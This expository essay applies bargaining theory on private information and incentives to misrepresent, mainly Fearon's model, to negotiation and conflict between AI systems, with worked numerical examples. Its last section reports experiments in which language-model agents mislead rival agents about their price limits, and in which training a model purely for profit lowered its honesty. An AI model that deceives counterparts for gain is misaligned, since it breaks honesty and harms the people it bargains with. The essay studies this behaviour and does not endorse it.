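# Private information and incentives to misrepresent as causes of conflict between AI systems

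## Why rational rivals would fight at all

Private information is one of the standard explanations in bargaining theory for conflicts that leave everybody worse off. Two rivals may fight even though both stand to lose, because each is unsure how strong or determined the other is and neither can trust what the other says about it. Political scientists developed this explanation for wars between states. Legal scholars use similar reasoning to explain why some lawsuits go to trial when a settlement would have saved both sides the expense. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to software agents that bargain with each other, and to the more distant prospect of AI systems that fight.

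Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, posed the puzzle in the form most later writers use. Both sides lose soldiers and money in a war, whoever wins. If a war ends with one state holding two thirds of a disputed province, both states would have done better to agree to that division beforehand. An expected gain can explain why a state prefers war to the status quo, but both states would still have done better with a settlement that gave that state slightly more than it could expect from war after subtracting its losses.

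Fearon limits the puzzle to parties that act as single, rational agents. He leaves out leaders who misjudge their own interests and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer from it, though he thinks both matter in practice.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, where a and b are positive and in the same units as the prize.

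A can then expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a from a fight, which is p − a. B can expect 1 − p − b. Now suppose a peaceful deal gives A the share x and B the rest, 1 − x. A prefers the deal if x > p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x < p + b. Both prefer the deal to a fight whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both parties prefer to fighting. Its ends come from the parties' reservation values. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than fight or walk away. A must get at least p − a, and B must get at least 1 − p − b, which leaves at most p + b for A. The range is therefore a + b wide, the total cost of the fight, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1. As long as fighting costs anything, there is a deal that both parties would accept instead.

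In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each player at least $31. If one player's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, the splits that both prefer to fighting give that player between $60 and $100, a range as wide as before. A difference in strength therefore changes who should get more, but there are still deals that leave both players better off than fighting.

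The costs a and b are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a party that cares little about the stakes has a high cost even if it would suffer little damage.

The result rests on three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. The prize must be divisible. Each party must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If the parties dislike risk, the range of settlements they both prefer to fighting is wider, and it would exist even if fighting did no damage and used no resources. Fearon compares a leader who likes the gamble to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many such leaders have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

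That last assumption is less safe for AI systems, since their preferences come from training, which could go wrong. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists ways that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities or better, might acquire what it calls conflict-prone preferences. For instance, training that rewards an agent for beating its opponents could select for spite. A spiteful agent counts some of the damage to its rival as a gain, which offsets part of its own losses from fighting and narrows the bargaining range. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that spite would be strong enough to offset those losses entirely.

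### What each side does not know

If A knew p and b, it could ask for a share just short of p + b, and B would accept. Private information can prevent this agreement. One party knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. This information may concern capability, meaning what a party can do in a conflict, which determines its chance of winning. It may also concern resolve, meaning how much loss a party will accept rather than concede, given its chance of winning. B's capability affects p, and a resolute B has a low b.

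Bargaining theorists describe the resulting uncertainty in terms of types, which are the possible versions of a party, such as strong or weak, that its opponent cannot rule out. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight, and fighting has a cost of 0.2 for A. B may be a resolute type with a cost of 0.05 or an irresolute type with a cost of 0.3. The resolute type will let A have at most 0.55 of the prize, and the irresolute type will let it have up to 0.8. If A demands 0.7, the irresolute type gives in and the resolute type fights. A could avoid a fight by demanding a share between 0.3 and 0.55, which would be acceptable to A and both types of B. But A may decide that demanding 0.7 is worth the risk of a fight.

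Uncertainty about capability can also keep rivals from seeing that a deal acceptable to both exists. Suppose two players dispute $100 and a fight would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. More generally, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p, B puts its own at r, and fighting would cost them a and b respectively, as shares of the prize. They will find no deal acceptable to both if p + r − 1 is greater than a + b, that is, if their combined overconfidence exceeds the combined cost of fighting.

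To explain how two rational parties could disagree in this way, Fearon borrows the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, or at least one has reasoned imperfectly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures between humans and AI systems for three reasons: AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. The last reason is not private information in Fearon's sense, because two parties could share every fact they had and still draw different conclusions.

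### Why ignorance is not enough

Rivals who don't know each other's strength or resolve could ask, and both would gain from an honest exchange because it would show them where the bargaining range lies. Fearon therefore argues that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information", and that an explanation must include whatever prevents the parties from sharing it.

Rational rivals may fight because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or resolve. Each party wants to avoid the fight but also wants good terms, and it can often get better terms by appearing stronger or more determined than it is. Sometimes it does better to hide a strength that the opponent could prepare against. In either case, the opponent can't rely on the party's statements, even the true ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a used car. The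 owner of a sound car would like the buyer to know its condition, but the buyer can't rely on the owner's report, so the sale may fall through even though both wanted it.

Clifton words the condition a little differently, as private information and incentives "not to disclose". He also allows for parties that are willing to reveal the truth but have no practical way to prove it. This addition is important for AI systems, though it may look minor for states, because the means of proof might change.

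### The other two explanations

Fearon accepts two further explanations as logically sound: the parties may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be indivisible. Parties who know everything about each other can still fight because one of them would have reason to break the agreement later. Even if they also trust each other completely, they can fight over indivisible stakes because none of the few possible outcomes falls inside the bargaining range.

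In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. This is a pure commitment problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the players already know everything relevant, so better communication would not help them.

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of the three causes, since parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Clifton adds that a lottery only works if the loser will honour the result, so an indivisible prize can become a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility should itself be seen as a commitment problem. He notes that formal work on war generally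 names all three causes, but that most analyses had concentrated on information.

Clifton also names a cause that is not on Fearon's list. Two parties may each commit in advance to accepting only certain terms, without knowing the other's commitment, and then find that their terms are incompatible. This could happen even if both were completely honest about their strength and resolve.

### What conflict between AI systems could mean

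Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. This includes wars, lawsuits, and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. The broad definition fits the theory because the bargaining range exists wherever failing to agree destroys value, with or without violence.

The mildest conflicts are failed negotiations between software agents, which researchers can already observe. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade personal belongings on behalf of about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The paper uses a similar setting to explain why such negotiations are difficult. A buyer's agent has to know that its owner hopes to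 pay $500 but would go to $1,000. If the seller's agent learns the second figure, it knows it can push the price up to $1,000.

In one experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged offers over a single good. Every case had a price at which both would profit, and in one condition the researchers told both agents this without revealing the figures. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, limited to four messages, still failed to agree in 30 per cent of negotiations. When the researchers revealed the exact cost and value, failures dropped below 7 per cent, though the agreed prices also became much more lopsided. The test used only 15 pairs of costs and values, and the short message limit surely contributed to the failures. Even so, it shows that agents can miss a profitable deal when they know one exists but do not know which prices would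 benefit both.

In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargain over the use of a road, each with a private target and a public claim. In one case, an agent privately aimed for 0.65 but publicly claimed 0.70, and the two sides eventually agreed. In another, the agents' public claims remained incompatible through all five rounds.

The stakes are higher when AI systems advise commanders or control weapons. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models ran eight simulated nations, and all five models tested showed some escalation. The experiment is a warning about how such models behave in a crisis, though it is not specifically evidence about private information. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is about AI-enabled systems that contribute to states' decisions to go to war. In such cases, the parties to the conflict are still governments, and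 the private information may be theirs.

Rivals can also fight over AI itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build a system far beyond human ability. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war from both private information and commitment problems, and puts more weight on commitment problems. Firms could face a milder version of this conflict, with lawsuits or sabotage instead of military force.

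### Would more capable systems avoid it?

Hammond and colleagues argue that conflict caused by private information may persist even as AI systems improve. Information is a strategic asset, so a self-interested agent has reason to guard any informational advantage it has. An agent that doesn't know its counterpart's limits must weigh the benefit of demanding better terms against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides' demands will be incompatible. The failure comes from the agents' incentives rather than from a mistake that a more capable agent would have avoided.

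Unequal capability could worsen the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents deployed across organisations, warns that an agent competing for a shared resource may misreport its priority or need, and that a stronger agent is better placed to find and exploit a flaw in a weaker one.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in which only the buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low. Nearly all ended in agreement. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost them money, while the weakest group did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The strongest also captured more of the available value, 98.9 per cent against 91.0, but took longer to agree. Once Liang and Xu charged for each round of delay, the strongest models captured 65.3 per cent and the weakest 65.4.

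This result fits Hammond and colleagues' conclusion better than it supports their reasoning. In the theoretical benchmark, ideal players with the same private information keep 96.4 per cent of the value after delay. Most of the models' losses therefore came from how they haggled, and better models might learn to haggle less. The researchers also set the penalty for delay themselves and treat it as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

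A more basic doubt about the argument is whether "capability" includes the ability to prove facts about oneself, which would affect the incentive to mislead in a way that better planning and prediction would not. Hammond and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems may have new ways to prove such facts, partly because they consist of machine-readable code. Clifton sees the same grounds for optimism but gives reasons why AI systems might lack this ability when it matters. They might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. Some facts about a complex system's willingness to fight might take too many resources to compute or verify. And if building a more transparent successor takes time and effort, an agent that stops to do it could fall behind a rival that doesn't.

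## The choice between a better deal and the risk of a fight

A can make an offer that every type of B would accept, or a tougher one that may start a fight. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, credit Powell with naming this choice the "risk-return tradeoff". Powell argues that the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

### A worked example

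Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A offers B a share, and B either takes it or fights. A would win a fight with probability 0.7 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q.

A fight is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong B. A weak B will therefore accept any share of at least 0.2, but a strong B will reject anything below 0.5.

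A has only two offers worth considering, 0.2 and 0.5. An offer between them gives a weak B more than necessary, and a strong B still refuses. An offer above 0.5 gives away more than even a strong B requires. If A offers less than 0.2, both types refuse and it has to fight, although it would rather give a weak B 0.2 and keep 0.8 than fight a weak B for an expected 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Both types accept 0.5, which leaves A with 0.5 for sure. If A offers 0.2 instead, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B fights, and A can then expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average the tough offer gives A

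0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q,

which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6.

At q = 0.4, A expects 0.60 from the tough offer and has a 0.4 chance of a fight. A fight destroys 0.2 of value, so the two sides together lose 0.08 on average. A bears all of this loss. If A knew B's type, it would offer 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one, and would keep 0.68 on average. B would get the equivalent of 0.2 if weak and 0.5 if strong in both cases. A accepts the loss of 0.08 because it would lose more with the safe offer, which would give a weak B 0.3 more than necessary, or 0.18 on average.

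If B turns out to be strong, A would have done better to offer 0.5. Its offer was still the best one given what it knew, and it would be right to make the same offer to another opponent. Fearon notes that people often explain wars as wrong guesses of this kind. In 1950, for instance, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North.

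A ends up fighting only the strong type. At q = 0.4, A would beat a randomly chosen B 58 per cent of the time, but it wins only 40 per cent of the fights that happen. Anyone who studied only those fights would underestimate A's strength against its opponents in general.

### What makes a fight more likely

Let d be the difference between A's chances of beating a weak B and a strong B, which is 0.3 in the example. Compared with the safe offer, the tough one gains A an extra d if B is weak and loses it the total cost of fighting, a + b, if B is strong. A therefore takes the risk when

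(1 − q)d > q(a + b), or q < d / (d + a + b).

Lower costs and a wider gap between the types both raise this threshold, so A takes the risk in more cases. Which side bears the costs makes no difference, because A can offer a strong B less when fighting would cost B more.

Higher costs do not always make fights rarer, though. At q = 0.4, A keeps making the tough offer until the total cost of fighting reaches 0.45. Until then, the chance of a fight stays at 0.4 but each fight does more damage, so the average loss rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Above 0.45, A makes the safe offer and there are no fights.

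A higher q also makes a fight more likely, but only up to 0.6. Below that value, the chance of a fight equals q. Above it, A makes the safe offer to everyone, so there is no fight. Fights are therefore most likely when q is just below 0.6, where strong opponents are common but not common enough to make A cautious.

### Many possible types

If B has only two possible strengths, a small change can make A switch from one offer to the other. If B could have any strength within some range, A can adjust its offer gradually.

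Let F(y) be the probability that B would accept a share y, and let f(y) be the density of types whose minimum is exactly y. Suppose A raises its offer from y by a tiny amount e. It pays e more to every type that would have accepted anyway, which costs F(y)e on average. It also avoids a fight with the types whose minimum lies between y and y + e, and the probability of meeting one of them is f(y)e. These types are almost indifferent between the deal and a fight, so A keeps nearly all of the a + b that peace saves. A should go on raising its offer until the cost equals the gain:

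F(y) = (a + b)f(y).

Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. B's minimum share is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.5, so f(y) = 1/0.3 and F(y) = (y − 0.2)/0.3. The condition becomes y − 0.2 = 0.2, so A offers 0.4. One third of B's possible types have a minimum share above 0.4, and these types fight.

A expects about 0.517 from this offer, compared with 0.5 from the safe one. It accepts a one-in-three chance of a fight to gain less than 0.02 on average, while the two sides together lose about 0.067.

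For any uniform distribution, A offers the weakest type's minimum plus the total cost of fighting. The chance of a fight is 1 − (a + b)/d, where d is now the width of the range. If a + b is at least d, the chance is zero. The table compares the two versions of the example.

| Change to the example | With two types, A risks a fight if q is below | With uniform types, chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
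| None | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fighting costs each side 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fighting costs each side 0.2 | 0.43 | 0 |
| A beats the weakest B with probability 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| A beats the weakest B with probability 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

Other distributions of B's strength can give different results. If the very strongest types are rare enough, A will risk fighting them even when the costs of fighting are high, because an offer they would accept would give almost every other type more than it needs to accept. Fearon solves the case in which B's costs of fighting are hidden instead of its strength, and finds that A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own costs are small enough.

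### Dislike of risk

So far A has cared only about its average payoff. Suppose instead it dislikes risk and values a share x at √x, so a guaranteed half is worth 0.71. If we keep the value of a fight with a strong B at 0.3, A now makes the tough offer only when q is below about 0.32. At q = 0.4 it would make the safe offer and avoid a fight.

If B dislikes risk in the same way, it also settles for less. A strong B accepts 0.25 and a weak B accepts 0.04, so A saves less by being tough, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. Risk aversion makes fights less likely in this example but does not rule them out.

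### Private information on both sides

A may have private information too. Not knowing A's costs doesn't change B's answer to a given offer, because the value of a fight to B depends only on B's own costs and on who would win. But if B doesn't know A's strength, it has to treat the offer as evidence of that strength. A low offer might come from a strong A that expects to win, or from a weak A that is imitating a strong one.

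The result could depend heavily on who makes offers and in what order. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by asking what any bargaining procedure could achieve, as long as each side can reject a deal and fight. They show that if both sides are uncertain about their relative strength and the damage from fighting is small enough, every such procedure carries some risk of war.

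The running example has a similar limit even though only B has private information. A procedure that always avoids a fight must give both types of B the same terms, since otherwise a weak B would imitate a strong one. A strong B needs at least 0.5, which leaves A with at most 0.5. But A can expect 0.6 − 0.3q from fighting whichever B it meets. When q is below one third, this is more than 0.5, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

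When q is between one third and 0.6, fights happen because A makes the final offer. At q = 0.4, fighting an unknown B is worth 0.48 to A. If B made the final offer instead, both types of B could offer A 0.48, and A would have no reason to refuse.

### Counteroffers

The example also assumes that B must either accept the offer or fight, but real negotiators can usually make a counteroffer. Powell (1996) studied bargaining in which either party can impose an outcome, for example by invoking an arbitration clause or by leaving a coalition government to force an election. In his model of crises between states, the sides take turns making offers for as long as they like, and war begins only if one of them chooses it. But a dissatisfied state that gets too low an offer still goes to war instead of making a counteroffer.

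Leventoğlu and Tarar attribute this result to the timing in Powell's model, where a state can go to war only in a round in which the other side makes the offer. Suppose B holds 0.1 of the prize, could get the equivalent of 0.5 by fighting, and values the next round's payoff at 0.9 of this round's. If B makes a counteroffer, A knows that B cannot fight until the next round, so A will concede only 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. B does better to fight at once, which is worth 0.5 to B.

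When Leventoğlu and Tarar let either side go to war in any round, they found peaceful equilibria as well. A patient B can refuse a low offer and make a counteroffer, which A accepts. Equilibria in which a low offer leads to war still exist, and they are the only ones if B is impatient. Leventoğlu and Tarar think the peaceful outcome is more plausible when both are possible, but their model does not guarantee it.

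The Agadir Crisis of 1911 is an example of peaceful haggling. Germany first demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several offers and counteroffers, it settled for much less.

A leader may be impatient because they expect to lose power soon, because messages travel slowly, or because the other side is mobilising during the talks. Software agents can exchange offers almost instantly, which should help them avoid this kind of breakdown. The advantage could disappear if one agent gains strength while they negotiate, or if someone limits the number of messages, as Erdogan and colleagues did in their experiment.

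### Better offers after a refusal

A can also learn about B by starting with a low offer and improving it over time. In this process, called screening, weaker types settle early and stronger types hold out for more. Powell sees some of this in the growing concessions that Britain and France made to Germany in the 1930s, hoping to satisfy Hitler while giving up as little as possible.

Screening is difficult because A cannot commit to keeping its offer low. Suppose A offers 0.2, B refuses, and A can end the fight at any moment with a new offer. If only a strong B would refuse, A should immediately offer 0.5. But a weak B can foresee this and will refuse 0.2 as well. The less time passes between offers, the less a weak B loses by waiting, and the closer A's first offer must be to 0.5.

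In the extreme version of this argument, which economists call the Coase conjecture, a bargainer who can improve its offer at any moment cannot get better terms from weaker types, so agreement comes almost at once. In the running example at q = 0.4, A would get about 0.5 instead of the 0.60 it expects when it can make only one offer. The two sides would avoid an average loss of 0.08, and a weak B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2.

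Fearon (2021) finds that this argument works when B's private information is only about its costs. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, so does the length of the war. In that case, private information alone cannot explain a long war between parties who can make offers quickly.

*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) models a war in which A doesn't know how strong B is. Either side may collapse at any moment, and a weak B is more likely to collapse than a strong one. Because B can always fight on, a strong B will reject a low offer however often A repeats it. If B is probably weak, A would rather fight on than offer enough to satisfy a strong B. A will make a high offer only once B has survived long enough to convince A that B is strong. Meanwhile, a weak B may "feign strength" by holding out for the same offer.

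The condition for a long war is that fighting to the end is worth more to A and a strong B combined than the whole prize. In the running example, this condition holds when q is below one third, the same range in which no procedure can guarantee peace. Baliga and Sjöström call it the lemons condition because a lemon is a bad car, and the problem resembles Hammond and colleagues' used-car example. They assume that any deal would be binding, so fear of a broken promise does not prolong the wars in their model.

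The formula can give substantial delays. Suppose both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and each gets 0.4 of the prize's normal annual benefit while they fight. A collapses at a rate of 0.2 a year, a weak B at 0.4 and a strong B at 0.1. If A initially thinks B is strong with probability 0.4, a strong B will fight for at least a year with probability 0.57 or more, no matter how quickly A can make new offers. These rates are illustrative, and the result depends on them.

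Baliga and Sjöström describe an earlier model by Powell in which the parties can negotiate only between battles of fixed length. If B is likely enough to be weak, there is some chance that they fight at least one battle, even if they can exchange many offers before it. The battle, rather than the offers, separates a weak B from a strong one, because a weak B expects to lose more by fighting it.

Screening can also fail because A cannot commit to not lowering its offer later. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) considers a government that can reduce its offer once a rebel group has shown weakness by accepting. If a weak group accepts 0.35, for example, the government might soon offer it only 0.2. Weak groups therefore have reason to reject offers they would accept if the terms were permanent, and the government may be unable to tell them apart from strong ones. Fearon uses this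 to explain why the two sides in most wars spend long periods fighting without making serious offers.

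## Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

B could end A's uncertainty by saying whether it is strong or weak, if A had reason to believe it. In the running example, a strong B needs a share of 0.5 and a weak B will settle for 0.2. Suppose A believes B and offers 0.5 if B says it is strong and 0.2 if B says it is weak. A weak B then gains 0.3 by lying, so both types say they are strong and A learns nothing. At q = 0.4, A goes back to offering 0.2 whatever B says, and the chance of a fight is still 0.4. A cannot solve this by rewarding honesty, because a weak B would want the same 0.5 that it could get by lying.

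Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that nobody can check and that don't themselves affect either side's payoff. In Fearon's general version of the result, B can make any such statement about its interests before A makes its demand. A makes the same demand regardless of what B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The result leaves out cases in which A chooses at random among several demands. In 1914, German leaders could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon thinks believable answers might have prevented the war, but Germany would have had no reason to believe what Russia and Britain said.

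Talk can be informative when the parties' interests are less directly opposed. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision have no reason to lie about which way they will turn. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) finds that rivals can sometimes inform each other through talk alone if they are bargaining over two issues at once. A threat over one issue is most convincing when its target seems highly resolved on that issue and does not seem to lack resolve on the other. This is probably because such a target is dangerous to threaten, so a state that cared more about the other issue would press that one instead. With a single prize to divide, B has no other issue to press, and every type of B wants more of the prize.

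### Bluffing and feigning weakness

A weak B that claims to be strong is bluffing. Fearon notes that states also exaggerate to deter future challengers, so a bluff may be worthwhile even when the present stakes are small. States sometimes hide their strength, or hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, models a strong party that is tempted both to show its strength and to hide it. Appearing strong would get it a better deal in bargaining, but appearing weak would let it surprise its opponent if they ended up fighting.

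Suppose surprise raises a strong B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. A fight is worth 0.6 to a strong B that has kept its strength secret. If B reveals its strength, A can prepare, which brings the value of a fight to B back down to 0.5, and A has no reason to offer more than that. B therefore does better to say nothing, refuse A's low offer and attack. A gets only 0.2 from the fight, though it would have given B 0.5 and kept the other half if it had known B was strong.

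Slantchev (2008) uses China's entry into the Korean War as a motivating case. When the United States was considering whether to continue into North Korea, it consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions, read the Chinese press closely, and concluded that China would stay out. According to Slantchev, it estimated in late November 1950 that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in the country. The actual number was more than 300,000. Slantchev quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who found the secrecy hard to explain because a hidden army cannot deter anyone. If China expected to have to fight anyway, surprise may have been more useful to it than deterrence.

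Feigned weakness makes the information problem worse. If only weak parties bluffed, A could infer that a B that made no effort to look strong was weak. In Slantchev's model, A cannot safely infer this, because a strong B may prefer to let A underestimate it, even though B is best able to correct the mistake.

### Signals that cost something

B can be more convincing if it sends a costly signal, which is an action that a weak or unwilling party would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends something up front that it can't get back, such as by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down. For instance, a leader who promises on television to defend an ally may lose office for breaking the promise.

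A large sunk cost doesn't by itself show that B is strong. In the running example, a strong B wouldn't spend anything to convince A, because A's final offer leaves it with 0.5 whether they agree or fight. Suppose instead that A and B split the savings from peace evenly once A thinks it knows B's type. A then gives 0.6 to a B it thinks is strong and 0.3 to one it thinks is weak. A strong B that fails to convince A can still fight for 0.5, so it gains only 0.1 by convincing A, while a weak B gains 0.3 by passing as strong. If a military parade costs both types the same, a weak B will pay for any parade that a strong B would pay for. The parade is informative only if it costs a strong B less than 0.1 and a weak B more than 0.3, perhaps because the weak B would have to buy the tanks first.

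A signal that costs every state the same can still be informative if states differ in how much they want the prize. A state that values a province at $100 million might spend $30 million on a garrison to deter a challenger, but a state that values it at $20 million would not.

Tying hands works differently, because it can change what B will do as well as what A believes. In the earlier example of A's final offer, suppose B publicly promises to refuse anything below 0.5 and would lose 0.3 by breaking the promise. A weak B would now rather fight for 0.2 than accept less than 0.5. If both types make the promise, A learns nothing about B's strength but has to treat both types as if they were strong. At q = 0.4, A expects 0.48 from fighting a B of unknown type, so it offers 0.5 and there is no fight. At q = 0.3, A expects 0.51, so it fights every B, including the weak ones that would have settled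 for 0.2 without the promise.

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Both ways of conveying information have drawbacks. Money spent on a garrison is gone even if nobody would have attacked. A promise requires no spending if it works, but it may cause a war if it fails.

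### Why no bargaining procedure solves the problem

Perhaps the parties only need a better way to negotiate, such as sealed bids or a neutral mediator. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that for a buyer and a seller of a single good, no such procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. The buyer knows the most it would pay, b, and the seller knows the least it would accept, s. The theorem assumes that:

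- each side knows only how likely the other's possible limits are, and its own limit tells it nothing more about them;
- each limit can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a profitable trade is possible but not certain;
- both sides care only about their average profit;
- either side can walk away if it expects to lose;
- no outsider subsidises the trade;
- each side can claim to have any limit it likes.

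Under these conditions, every procedure sometimes fails to produce a trade when b is greater than s.

The theorem covers every procedure because of what economists call the revelation principle. Any procedure can be replaced, with the same outcome, by a mediator who asks each side for its limit and then negotiates for it exactly as that side would have done. Neither side gains by lying, because the mediator would then negotiate worse for it. So if no mediator who gets honest answers can secure every profitable trade, no procedure can.

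The mediator fails because it would lose money by making both sides honest. If the price depended on the buyer's stated limit, the buyer would understate it. The mediator can prevent this by charging the buyer s, the seller's limit, whenever they trade. Similarly, it can keep the seller from overstating its limit by paying it b, the buyer's limit. But b is greater than s in every worthwhile trade, so the mediator pays out more than it receives. Each side has to get the whole gain from the trade, so together they must receive twice what the trade produces.

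If both limits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average gain is 1/6, but any scheme that completes every profitable trade must give the two sides at least 1/3 between them. Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's limit, b, exceeds the seller's limit, s, by at least 1/4. About 44 per cent of profitable trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84 per cent of the total gain.

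The theorem doesn't carry over directly to war. If everyone knows of a price that both sides would accept, they can use it, and when both sides lose something by fighting, there is always some deal they both prefer to a fight. Fey and Ramsay's result fits rivals who don't know each other's strength better, because a hidden strength changes what a fight is worth to both of them. But both results assume that each type can imitate any other.

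Verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a form that the other party can check and that cannot be faked, would remove that assumption. If a strong B proved its strength, a weak B could not copy the proof. A could then offer 0.5 to a B with proof and 0.2 to a B without it, so a weak B could no longer gain 0.3 by lying.

### Do today's AI agents misrepresent?

The theory assumes that a party will mislead its rival whenever it gains by doing so. Developers usually train language models to be honest, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that this training is not enough to stop the models from misleading rivals for gain.

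Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 320 negotiations each. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also rated the agents' honesty about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against their own interest. Withholding information without lying would score 2.

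When only one agent knew both limits, it scored between 1.01 and 1.26 on average, close to the rating for claims that are misleading but technically true. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The deception was not profitable, since the better-informed agent usually got less than half of the gain. The agents also didn't need deception to reach a deal, because the researchers set the limits so that one price, $2.10 for the rice, was always acceptable to both sides.

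Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit. Training the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller moved the price in the seller's favour by 35 or 47 per cent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When the model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available gain.

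The researchers never rewarded deception directly, so this is good evidence that training for profit can make an agent less honest. It is less clear how much of the change was lying. In an example from the model trained in both roles, the messages stayed as bland as before, while the price offers became more extreme. The judge saw both the offers and the messages, and may have counted some hard bargaining as dishonesty. The training also used only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

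*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studied the offers agents made rather than their honesty. Five models negotiated in every pairing over 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A third of the listings had no price that both sides could accept, so these agents, unlike the rice sellers, did not know whether a deal was possible, as the theorem requires. Agents that opened far from their real limit and conceded gradually won the largest share of the gain and closed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

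An extreme opening offer hides a bargainer's limit without misstating it, and the prompts in this experiment recommended aggressive openings. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat. Training an agent to bargain therefore doesn't always make it tougher, because much depends on which outcomes are rewarded.

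Liang and Xu tested imitation more directly in supply-chain negotiations. A buyer that expects low demand wants the seller to know this because it can't afford to pay much, while one that expects high demand has reason to pose as a low-demand buyer. The researchers classified the strategy behind each of the buyer's turns. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8 per cent per negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Low-demand buyers signalled their true type at a rate of 64.7 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for high-demand buyers.

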